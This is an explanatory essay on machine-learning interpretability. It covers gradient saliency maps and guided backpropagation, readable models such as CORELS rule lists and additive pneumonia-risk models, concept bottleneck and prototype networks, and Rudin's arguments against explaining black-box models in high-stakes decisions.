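# From saliency maps and LIME to mechanistic explanations: three ways of explaining neural network decisions

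## Three questions people ask about a model's decision

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the decisions of learned models understandable to people. A model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. It might name the object in a photograph, or estimate a patient's risk of death from their medical record. Many of the most accurate models are neural networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such a network learns but not what it learns. Its builders can therefore know that it is usually right without knowing why it gave a particular answer.

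Researchers have responded by building models simple enough to understand directly, by explaining individual predictions of models that aren't, and by working out how a network solves a whole class of problems.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers using constants, called weights, that come from training. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a very small early network trained to complete facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to produce the right relatives.

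The network consists of units in layers. Each unit holds a single number, its activation. In the bottom layer 24 units stand for the people and 12 for the relationships, so Hinton posed the question about Colin's aunts by switching on one unit of each sort. Every unit higher up then computes its activation from the layer below. It takes a weighted sum,

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below and $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$. It then squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1:

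$$y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}} .$$

Without that second, nonlinear step, the layers together would be equivalent to one weighted sum. The activations pass through three intermediate ("hidden") layers to 24 output units, one for each person. Colin has two aunts, so two output units should come on.

Training changes only the weights. Hinton began with small random weights and measured the total error as half the sum of squared differences between actual and desired outputs. Back-propagation then calculates how much a slight change in each weight would change the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described this procedure the same year. A derivative is the rate at which one number changes as another changes, and a gradient is a list of derivatives, one for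 each of several quantities.

Hinton's two trees contain 104 facts. He trained the network on 100 of them, going through the set 1,500 times, and held back the other four as test data. This matters because a network can reproduce its training examples without having learned anything general from them. In two training runs that started from different random weights, the network got all four test facts right once and three right the other time, which is encouraging, though four cases are very few.

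An image classifier works in the same way on a larger scale. Its inputs are pixel brightnesses, and for each class, such as "dog" or "bus", it computes a number called the class score, which a last step usually turns into a probability. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. Many explanation methods instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the class score $S_c$ with respect to the inputs. Its component $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ is large when a slight change to pixel $x_i$ would change the score a lot. These values hold only near the image being explained.

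### Local, global and faithful explanations

An explanation can cover one prediction or the model's general behaviour. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) calls the first kind local and the second global. The two can differ and both be correct. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from chemistry, using a model that predicted whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. An epoxide group (a small ring containing oxygen) generally raised the predicted probability, but slightly lowered it in nearly all steroids. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to epoxides, so the local explanations had found a real exception that an average over all compounds would hide.

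Whether an explanation is true of the model is a separate question. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. For such a model, a picture highlighting the fish's body would be plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting the fingers would be accurate, even though it would look like a malfunction.

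Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that proposed European rules would give people a right to an explanation, but that nobody had settled how an explanation could be "proven correct and not merely appeasing". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model in its neighbourhood and aims for explanations that are both "interpretable and faithful". Faithfulness has proved harder to verify than interpretability. A decade later, Barez and colleagues still find that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether they seem intuitively plausible, not by rigorous testing.

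### The three questions

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into three threads, which they say roughly follow the field's changing aims. Each thread corresponds to a question someone might ask about a model.

*Can we build a model that people can read?* The researcher restricts the model's form before training it. The model might be a weighted sum of a few inputs, or a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Such a model is interpretable by design, so people can read it without a second tool to explain it. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) describes growing a decision tree from Colorado court records to find out what delayed criminal trials, then showing it to the state's judges. One branch separated District N, where delays were longer. Breiman didn't comment on that branch, but on the way out he heard one judge tell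 another that he had known that district was dawdling.

*Why did this model make this decision?* Here the model already exists and may be far too large to read. The researcher produces a post-hoc explanation, which is one made after training and without changing the model. The explanation is usually an attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores can form a picture called a saliency map, in which brighter pixels contributed more.

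*How does the model solve this general class of problems?* Answering this requires looking at the computations inside the model. Hinton did so for the family network by examining the weights from the 24 person units to the six hidden units just above them. One hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of these properties, since it represented each person as a separate unit. None of the six hidden units encoded a person's sex, probably because a relationship such as "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer.

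The last two questions have clearly different answers in this small network. An attribution for the answer about Colin's aunts could only divide the credit between the two inputs that were on, "Colin" and "has aunt". It would leave out generation and family branch, which let the network answer for people in general. Hinton identified these properties from the weights. A researcher today would also want to intervene by changing the activation of the generation unit and checking whether the answer moves to a different generation. Sharkey and colleagues reserve the name mechanistic interpretability for work on this last question, though others use the term more loosely. In work on attribution, a "feature" is an input variable, whereas in mechanistic work it is a property that the network represents internally.

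Lipton had earlier drawn a simpler division between transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). A model might be transparent as a whole, if a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time; in its parts, if each input and weight has an intuitive meaning; or in its training, if one can prove that the procedure reaches a unique solution. Lipton warned that familiar models don't necessarily pass these tests, since a very deep decision tree or a weighted sum over very many inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

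Mechanistic work fits awkwardly into Lipton's division between transparency and post-hoc explanation. It is about how the model works, which puts it with transparency, but it starts from a trained model, which makes it post-hoc. Lipton allowed for such cases, calling the division useful but not absolute. Using three questions instead of two gives the study of a trained network's internals its own category.

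### The field before 2012

People studied what networks compute long before interpretability was a recognised field. Barez and colleagues trace the history back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out which functions particular kinds of network could and could not represent. Their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research. Hinton's paper was part of the revival that followed. It dealt with distributed representation, in which a concept is represented by a pattern of activity over many units rather than by a single unit. In earlier demonstrations the experimenter had to choose suitable patterns, but Hinton's network learned its own, and some of its units had meanings that a person could name.

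Baron noted in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, a survey of the early literature, that studies of internal representations were specific to their domains, so researchers looked for a more general form of knowledge, such as the explicit if-then rules that an expert system reasons from. Many researchers worked on rule extraction in the 1990s. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, proposed it as a remedy for networks' "low degree of human comprehensibility". Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that without some capacity for explanation, trained networks might never realise their full potential.

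*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and uses the outputs to grow a decision tree that imitates it. The tree is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for a complex one. Craven and Shavlik judged their trees partly by fidelity, meaning agreement with the network. Fidelity is an early relative of faithfulness but a weaker requirement, because a tree can give the same outputs as a network while computing them differently.

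In a 2001 essay, Breiman drew on his years as a consultant to argue more broadly for putting the accurate model first. In one project he tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. He fitted regressions to five years of data and tested them on two more, but the false alarm rate was too high and the project failed. In another, a decision tree choosing among 1,500 yes-or-no questions detected chlorine in chemical compounds with 95% accuracy. Breiman described two cultures in statistics. One, to which he assigned 98% of statisticians, assumes that a particular random process produced the data and draws conclusions from the fitted constants. The other treats that process as unknown and judges a model by its accuracy on test data. He objected that the majority's conclusions describe the model's mechanism, not nature's.

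He also argued that more accurate models tend to be harder to interpret. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which take a vote among many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He wrote that the soundest path was "to go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". Others have since disputed this trade-off, most prominently the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

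Understanding why could still mean several things. Existing methods mostly ranked input variables by their importance over a whole dataset, and Baehrens and colleagues objected that this "ensemble view" gives no answer for the individual case. For a model that outputs a probability $p(x)$, they defined the explanation of one prediction, at the point $x_0$, as the gradient

$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0} .$$

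The sign of each entry shows whether raising that variable would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. They trained their mutation model on 2,000 compounds and explained its predictions for another 4,512, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of ten known toxic substructures had positive gradients, and all five known detoxifying ones had negative gradients. Nobody had given the model this knowledge, so the agreement is good evidence that it had learned real chemistry.

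The result is a less direct test of the explanations, since agreement with experts measures how plausible they are, not how faithful they are to the model. The case for their faithfulness is that the gradient is the model's own derivative, so it cannot misdescribe the model locally. This guarantee does not hold for classifiers that output only a label. For those, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a substitute model to the labels and took its gradient instead, so two classifiers that agreed on every label would receive identical explanations even if they worked differently inside.

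### Large image networks and after

In 2012 a network nicknamed AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, while Hinton's family network had 576 connections, judging by the sizes of its layers.

Size was only part of the problem. Methods from the previous decades had mostly used inputs that mean something on their own, such as a count of epoxide groups or the district of a court. Du and colleagues describe a shift from variables that people design to representations that a network learns from raw data. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so an if-then rule about pixels would explain very little. The new networks were also so accurate that it was hard to argue, for images at least, that people should go back to models they could read.

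The remaining option was to explain the networks' decisions after the fact. Sharkey and colleagues link the growing interest in why a model made a particular decision to these larger networks, and they say the main difficulty was finding attribution methods that would scale. Gradients scale well because, as Hinton had already pointed out, the backward pass of back-propagation takes about as much computation as running the network forwards. Scoring every pixel in an image therefore takes little more computation than the prediction itself.

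Other researchers looked inside the same networks at almost the same time. In 2014 work described by Barez and colleagues, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed ways to visualise what AlexNet's layers had learned, and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, say that attribution and the study of internals "emerged concurrently". They say attribution drew more attention at first because most models were classifiers, and that the emphasis moved to internal mechanisms once general-purpose models such as large language models arrived.

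The three lines of work overlap, and none has replaced the others. Hinton was examining hidden units more than twenty years before Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain single classifications. Sharkey and colleagues describe interpretability by design as still an active area, with new kinds of sparse decision tree and networks that must reason through concepts chosen by people. Barez and colleagues report that attribution remains in wide use for debugging and auditing, but judge it insufficient on its own for explaining the internal computation. Researchers also combine the approaches. Class activation mapping uses the activations of internal units to attribute a decision to parts of the input image, and some groups now train networks under sparsity constraints so that their internal mechanisms will be easier to work out afterwards.

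## The case for models that can be read directly

The best-known case for models that are interpretable by design is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail, parole or medicine, people should use a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one afterwards. A readable model's explanation is faithful because it is the calculation that produced the answer. Her "black boxes" include models too complicated for anyone to understand and simple ones that a company keeps secret.

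Rudin traces this view to a project on New York City's power grid. In a 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she recalls that the data included cable records from the 1880s and trouble tickets that hardly anyone could understand. Her first model, a black box, recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and fixing those faults made the simple models more accurate than the black boxes. She therefore rejects Breiman's trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for data whose variables already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. For such data she usually wants a sparse model, one with few conditions or terms, because people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once.

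### Decision trees and rule lists

In a decision tree, each answer determines the next question, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. That prediction is usually the most common outcome among the training cases that reached the same leaf. The answers along the path are the reason for the prediction.

CART, the method that Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984, grows a tree greedily. It picks the question that best separates the outcomes, does the same within each branch, and then prunes branches that help too little. It never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. Rudin complains that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. When a greedy tree performs badly, it is also hard to tell whether the cause is the greedy method or the restriction to trees.

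The alternative is to search for the best small model outright. Researchers define a cost,

$$\text{cost}(f)=\frac{\text{training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{all training cases}}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f),$$

and look for the model $f$ with the lowest cost. For a tree, the size can be the number of leaves. The constant $\lambda$ is the amount of error worth accepting to make the model smaller by one. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of error. Finding the minimum is computationally hard in general, so a practical method has to rule out most candidates without testing them.

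*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds certifiably optimal rule lists. A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. Any rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree.

CORELS chooses from a fixed set of conditions. In the experiment described below there were about 122, enough for 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and more than 200 million lists of four. The algorithm builds lists one rule at a time and remembers the best one so far. Since the first rule that fits a case decides it, no later rule can correct an earlier rule's mistake. Every longer list that starts the same way therefore has a penalty at least as high as the partial list's mistakes plus $\lambda$ for each of its rules. If that minimum is no lower than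 the penalty of the best list so far, CORELS discards the partial list and all its extensions. When no candidates remain, the best list is provably optimal for those conditions, that $\lambda$ and that training data, though another list may do better on new cases.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on recidivism, which they defined as a new criminal charge within two years. Their data came from the news organisation ProPublica and covered 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida. One of the lists that CORELS found reads, in full:

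1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences fits the second rule, so the model predicts a new charge. A 35-year-old with the same record fits none of the first three rules, so the model predicts no new charge.

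The comparison was with COMPAS, a proprietary tool used across the US justice system for decisions such as bail and parole. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), computes a risk score from 1 to 10 using 137 variables from a questionnaire. One question is how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would be readable if it weren't secret.

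The researchers split the data into ten parts and trained CORELS ten times, each time on nine parts, testing it on the remaining one. The resulting lists were nearly identical. They were right 66.5% of the time on average, against 66.0% for COMPAS when a medium or high score counted as predicting a new charge. The difference is well within the variation between test sets. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting no new charge for every defendant would have been right 54% of the time. But on these data the 137 variables gave COMPAS no visible advantage over lists based on age, sex and prior offences.

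The simple lists had the same racial disparity as COMPAS. Both wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black defendants than for white defendants, although CORELS never chose a rule about race even when race was available. Angelino and colleagues point to a possible cause in the data, where black defendants tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. They say it is much easier to argue about the fairness of a model that everyone can see, but they don't claim that their lists are fair.

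### Adding up separate scores

Rules suit sharp conditions, but risk often changes gradually with a quantity such as age. A generalised additive model handles this by giving each variable its own curve and adding up the results:

$$g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n).$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is its probability $p$. The constant $b$ is a baseline, and $f_1(x_1)$ is the score the first variable contributes at its current value. The function $g$ converts the probability to a scale on which the scores can be added, usually the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In general the curves can have any shape, and a person can read the model by looking at one graph per variable.

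In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model like this to predict whether patients would die of pneumonia. About one patient in ten died, which gives a baseline of −2.197. The scores below for age and for a fever above 41.5 °C come from their model. The two patients are imaginary, and all their other scores are zero.

| | Patient aged 86 | Patient aged 40 |
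|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Age | +0.35 | −0.27 |
| Fever above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Total | −0.847 | −1.467 |
| Probability of death, $1/(1+e^{-\text{total}})$ | 30% | 19% |

The fever adds the same score for both patients, which multiplies each patient's odds of dying by about 2.7. To let variables interact, Caruana and colleagues also added scores for ten pairs of variables and could draw each pair's scores as a heat map. One heat map showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest adults.

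The scores for a single patient look like an attribution, but they are exact because they add up to the prediction. This still works when a model is too big to read as a whole. The same researchers trained a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance, the largest contributions came from 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. A doctor could check that reasoning without reading the other terms, but would miss errors that affect only other patients.

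Scoring systems take this idea further by allowing only whole-number points, so people can add them up by hand. Doctors have written hundreds of these. The RiskSLIM algorithm, developed by Rudin and her collaborators, searches for the best points between −10 and 10 while penalising each variable used. It produced a five-item score for predicting arrest within three years of release, in which a total of 0 means a 26.9% risk and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

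### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model followed a large project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers also tried a system that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

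Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there was effective. But a hospital that used the prediction of low risk to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that made them safe.

Caruana and colleagues say the neural networks had certainly learned the same pattern from the same data. The researchers could have fixed it, for example by removing the asthma variable, but they abandoned the networks because they couldn't tell what other harmful patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the networks to rate them as low-risk too. The project used logistic regression instead, where correcting the asthma problem meant changing one weight.

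Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on data from 9,847 of that project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Nobody had noticed the other two patterns in the 1990s. According to the abstract of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the speaker believed that the old neural network had also learned about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody was alerted because the rule-based system hadn't produced rules about them. If so, the fear that the network had other, unknown problems was justified.

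A doctor can repair the additive model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph, and the other terms keep working. Choosing the right repair is harder. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthma patients average risk, and notes that even this may be too low. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing variable correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the model would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk.

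The graphs also revealed faults in the data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as 0, the same value they used when they hadn't measured the rate. Caruana and colleagues warn, however, against reading the graphs as evidence of causes, because adding or removing a variable could change the curves for the others. A readable model shows exactly what it computes, but it took medical knowledge to recognise that the asthma rule was dangerous.

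### Rudin's objections to explaining black boxes

Rudin's most general objection to keeping an accurate black box and explaining it afterwards is that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched the black box on every input would be an equally good model that people could read, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong about the model somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of cases, and users can't be sure which ones.

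This is a strong argument against global surrogates, such as the trees that TREPAN grows to imitate a network. Local methods can be defended against it, because they are meant to be accurate only for one prediction or its immediate neighbourhood. LIME's simple model doesn't have to agree with the black box about very different inputs. A gradient describes the model's slope at one point exactly, so an explanation can be true even if nobody could use it in place of the model. But someone using a local method still has to show that it is accurate near the case in question and how far that accuracy extends, and a defendant or loan applicant can't check either.

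Rudin also objects that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different variables. In her example, ProPublica fitted a regression to COMPAS scores in 2016 and concluded that black defendants received higher scores even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. The regression assumed that age has a straight-line effect. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested that assumption by plotting the scores against age. At each age, the lowest score should belong to someone with no criminal history and no other risk factors, so the lower edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. Along that edge, the score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that, rather than at the constant rate the regression assumed.

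This matters because the black defendants in the data were younger on average. If a straight line underestimates how much being young raises the score, a regression can wrongly attribute some of the difference to race. After subtracting their curve for age, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. They admit that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction, and they had no data on two of the five subscales that feed into the scores. Their analysis therefore can't rule out that COMPAS uses race or close substitutes for it, but it does undermine the inference that a model uses the same variables as its surrogate. Rudin would like people to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

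An accurate explanation can still leave out important information. Rudin shows that a photograph of a Siberian husky produces essentially the same saliency map for the class "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them or why it assigns one label rather than the other. Researchers often show only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. One photograph can't establish how common this is, and researchers have since tested saliency maps in controlled experiments.

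Rudin also objects that a judge may know something that isn't in the data and can't tell how much it should change a black-box score. COMPAS, for example, doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is. The judge has to combine that with the score somehow, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the score leaves it out.

Complicated models also invite mistakes in the input. If people filling in a form with 130 entries make an error in 1% of them, independently of each other, the chance of at least one error is

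$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73 .$$

The three-rule list needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, so the same error rate would affect about 3% of forms. This supports short models more than readable ones, since a readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem. Readability makes the errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. Angelino and colleagues mention that officials have miscalculated a bail score in serious criminal cases, even though the score is fully public and has only nine inputs.

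Rudin accepts that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies earn more from secret ones. She has proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She has never opposed all uses of black boxes. In 2026 she told AIhub that they are generally fine where errors matter little, or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs in a medical scan.

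### Readable steps inside neural networks

Rules about pixels explain little about decisions on photographs, so Rudin proposes asking how people explain such decisions to each other and building that form of reasoning into the network. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) offer a more formal test. A model is interpretable to someone if that person, given the same inputs translated into familiar terms, would reach the same result. Checking this for every input is infeasible even for a tiny image, since 100 black-or-white pixels have $2^{100}$ possible combinations. They therefore recommend basing the decision on a small number of concepts that the person already understands.

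Concept bottleneck models are designed to be read directly. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used them to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. One part of the network, $g$, takes the image $x$ and predicts ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second part, $f$, sees only those ten values and predicts the grade, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. The researchers resized a layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, then trained each unit to match labels people had provided. They also built a similar model to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The best versions were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on x-rays and slightly less accurate on birds.

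The main benefit is that a person can correct a concept and see the answer change. If a radiologist sees that a bone spur the model detected is an image artefact, she can change that value and the model will update the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. They did not test such corrections with practising radiologists.

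The correction only works if a unit represents the concept it is labeled with. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model to predict the final grade with little weight on the concepts, entering the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input image. That study relied on post-hoc explanation methods, so its conclusion is only as reliable as those methods. In any case, the part of the network that turns pixels into concepts is still a black box.

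These models also need people to label the concepts in the training data. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how researchers can reduce this labelling by using a small set of labelled examples to convert one layer of an already trained network.

Prototype networks don't need concept labels. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained one to identify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Ordinary network layers first turn the image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. The network has ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype is a list of numbers in the same format. For every prototype, the network finds the closest patch in the image and turns the distance $d$ between them into a similarity score,

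$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The score is near zero for a poor match and large for a close one. A weighted sum of these scores then decides the species. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against the prototype of that species' head, and only 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

During training, the researchers replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same species, so a user can see the image patch behind each score. Because the explanation is part of the computation, it avoids Rudin's objection to surrogates. But the network compares patches using lists of numbers produced by its own unreadable layers, so two patches it scores as similar may not look alike to a person. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, lists three reasons people consider them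 interpretable. One is that the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data, which the architecture does not guarantee.

Rudin is less optimistic about language models, saying in the 2026 interview that "we currently have no idea" how to make large ones interpretable. Backpack language models are one attempt on a small scale. A language model predicts the next word in a text, and in most of them the effect of each word depends on the rest of the text in complicated ways. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, instead gave each word 16 fixed "sense vectors", which are the same wherever the word appears. The model represents position $i$ in the text as a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far,

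$$o_i = \sum_j \sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell ,$$

where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of word $x_j$ and $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ is its weight. The scores for possible next words are a linear function of $o_i$, so each sense always favours the same words, and only the strength of its effect varies. One sense of "science" favours "fiction" and "literacy", while another favours "replication" and "citation".

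Researchers can therefore edit a word once and change its effect everywhere. For example, Hewitt and colleagues found that words for stereotypically gendered jobs, such as "CEO" and "nurse", tended to have a sense that carried the gender bias. In a limited test, shrinking that sense greatly reduced the difference between predictions of "he" and "she". However, their Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match an ordinary model with 124 million.

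The weights $\alpha$ can't be negative in the original design, so the context can reduce a sense's contribution to zero but can't turn it into evidence against a word. Skianis and Meladianos (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, removed that restriction. In a financial context, their model gives the river sense of "bank" a weight of −0.50. The change closed 31% of the remaining performance gap to an ordinary model of equal size on one dataset, though the advantage shrank as the models grew to 350 million parameters. In both designs, people can read what each sense contributes, but the weights still come from an ordinary network that they can't read.

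## Explaining one prediction by following gradients

Most neural networks in use are hard to interpret, but their owners rarely want to replace a network that works. Gradient methods explain these networks without changing them or requiring extra labels, and the simplest needs only one backward pass per explanation. Changing each pixel in turn and rerunning the network would instead take about 50,000 runs for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

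### Saliency maps

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman explained classifications of photographs by their gradients, an idea Baehrens and colleagues had earlier used on chemical compounds. Their convolutional network was trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Such a network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image, so it can detect a pattern wherever it appears.

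They started from a model that anyone can read. Suppose the score for a class $c$ were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, where $I$ is the image written as one long list of numbers, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The size of each weight would then show how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum, but near one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

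$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The weights are now the gradient of the class score at that image.

A colour image has three numbers for each pixel, so each pixel has three weights. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest of the three. If the weights for red, green and blue were 0.02, −0.07 and 0.01, the pixel's saliency would be 0.07. Without the sign, the map can't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

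Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to locate objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background's. Because a saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, they then used a standard segmentation program to divide the image by colour, and drew a box around the largest object region. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, entrants could make five guesses per image, each with a class and a box. This method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on labels showing where the objects were, while their network had trained only on class labels. The method still did better than their 2012 entry, a conventional system trained on locations, which had an error rate of 50.0%.

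The result shows that gradients tend to be larger on the object than elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because if a model recognises fish by the angler's fingers, a faithful map would highlight the fingers and do badly in this contest.

Simonyan and colleagues also used gradients to study what the network had learned about a class as a whole. They kept the weights fixed, started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to maximise $S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$, where the second term keeps the pixel values small. Each resulting image combines several aspects of the class. Mechanistic researchers later developed this technique into feature visualisation.

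### Guided backpropagation

Saliency maps are often grainy, with bright pixels scattered across the picture. Some researchers got cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass itself.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a deconvnet to show what activations in the middle of a network respond to. The deconvnet keeps one activation, sets the rest of its layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse, back to the pixels. In one case, several photographs with little in common strongly activated the same filter, and the deconvnet showed that the filter was responding to grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also used the deconvnet to examine AlexNet. Its first layer detected very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, so they made the filters smaller and spaced them more closely, which improved the network's accuracy.

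Simonyan and colleagues showed that a deconvnet computes almost the same thing as a gradient. The two differ only at the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common nonlinear step that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient passes a backward signal through a ReLU only if the unit was on during the forward pass. The deconvnet ignores the forward pass at this step and blocks negative backward signals instead. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined both conditions in guided backpropagation:

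| Forward input to the ReLU | Backward signal arriving | Gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| +2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" introduced guided backpropagation because the deconvnet relies on max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region, and the paper's network had no max-pooling. For the higher layers of that network, the deconvnet gave no recognisable picture, while guided backpropagation gave sharp ones.

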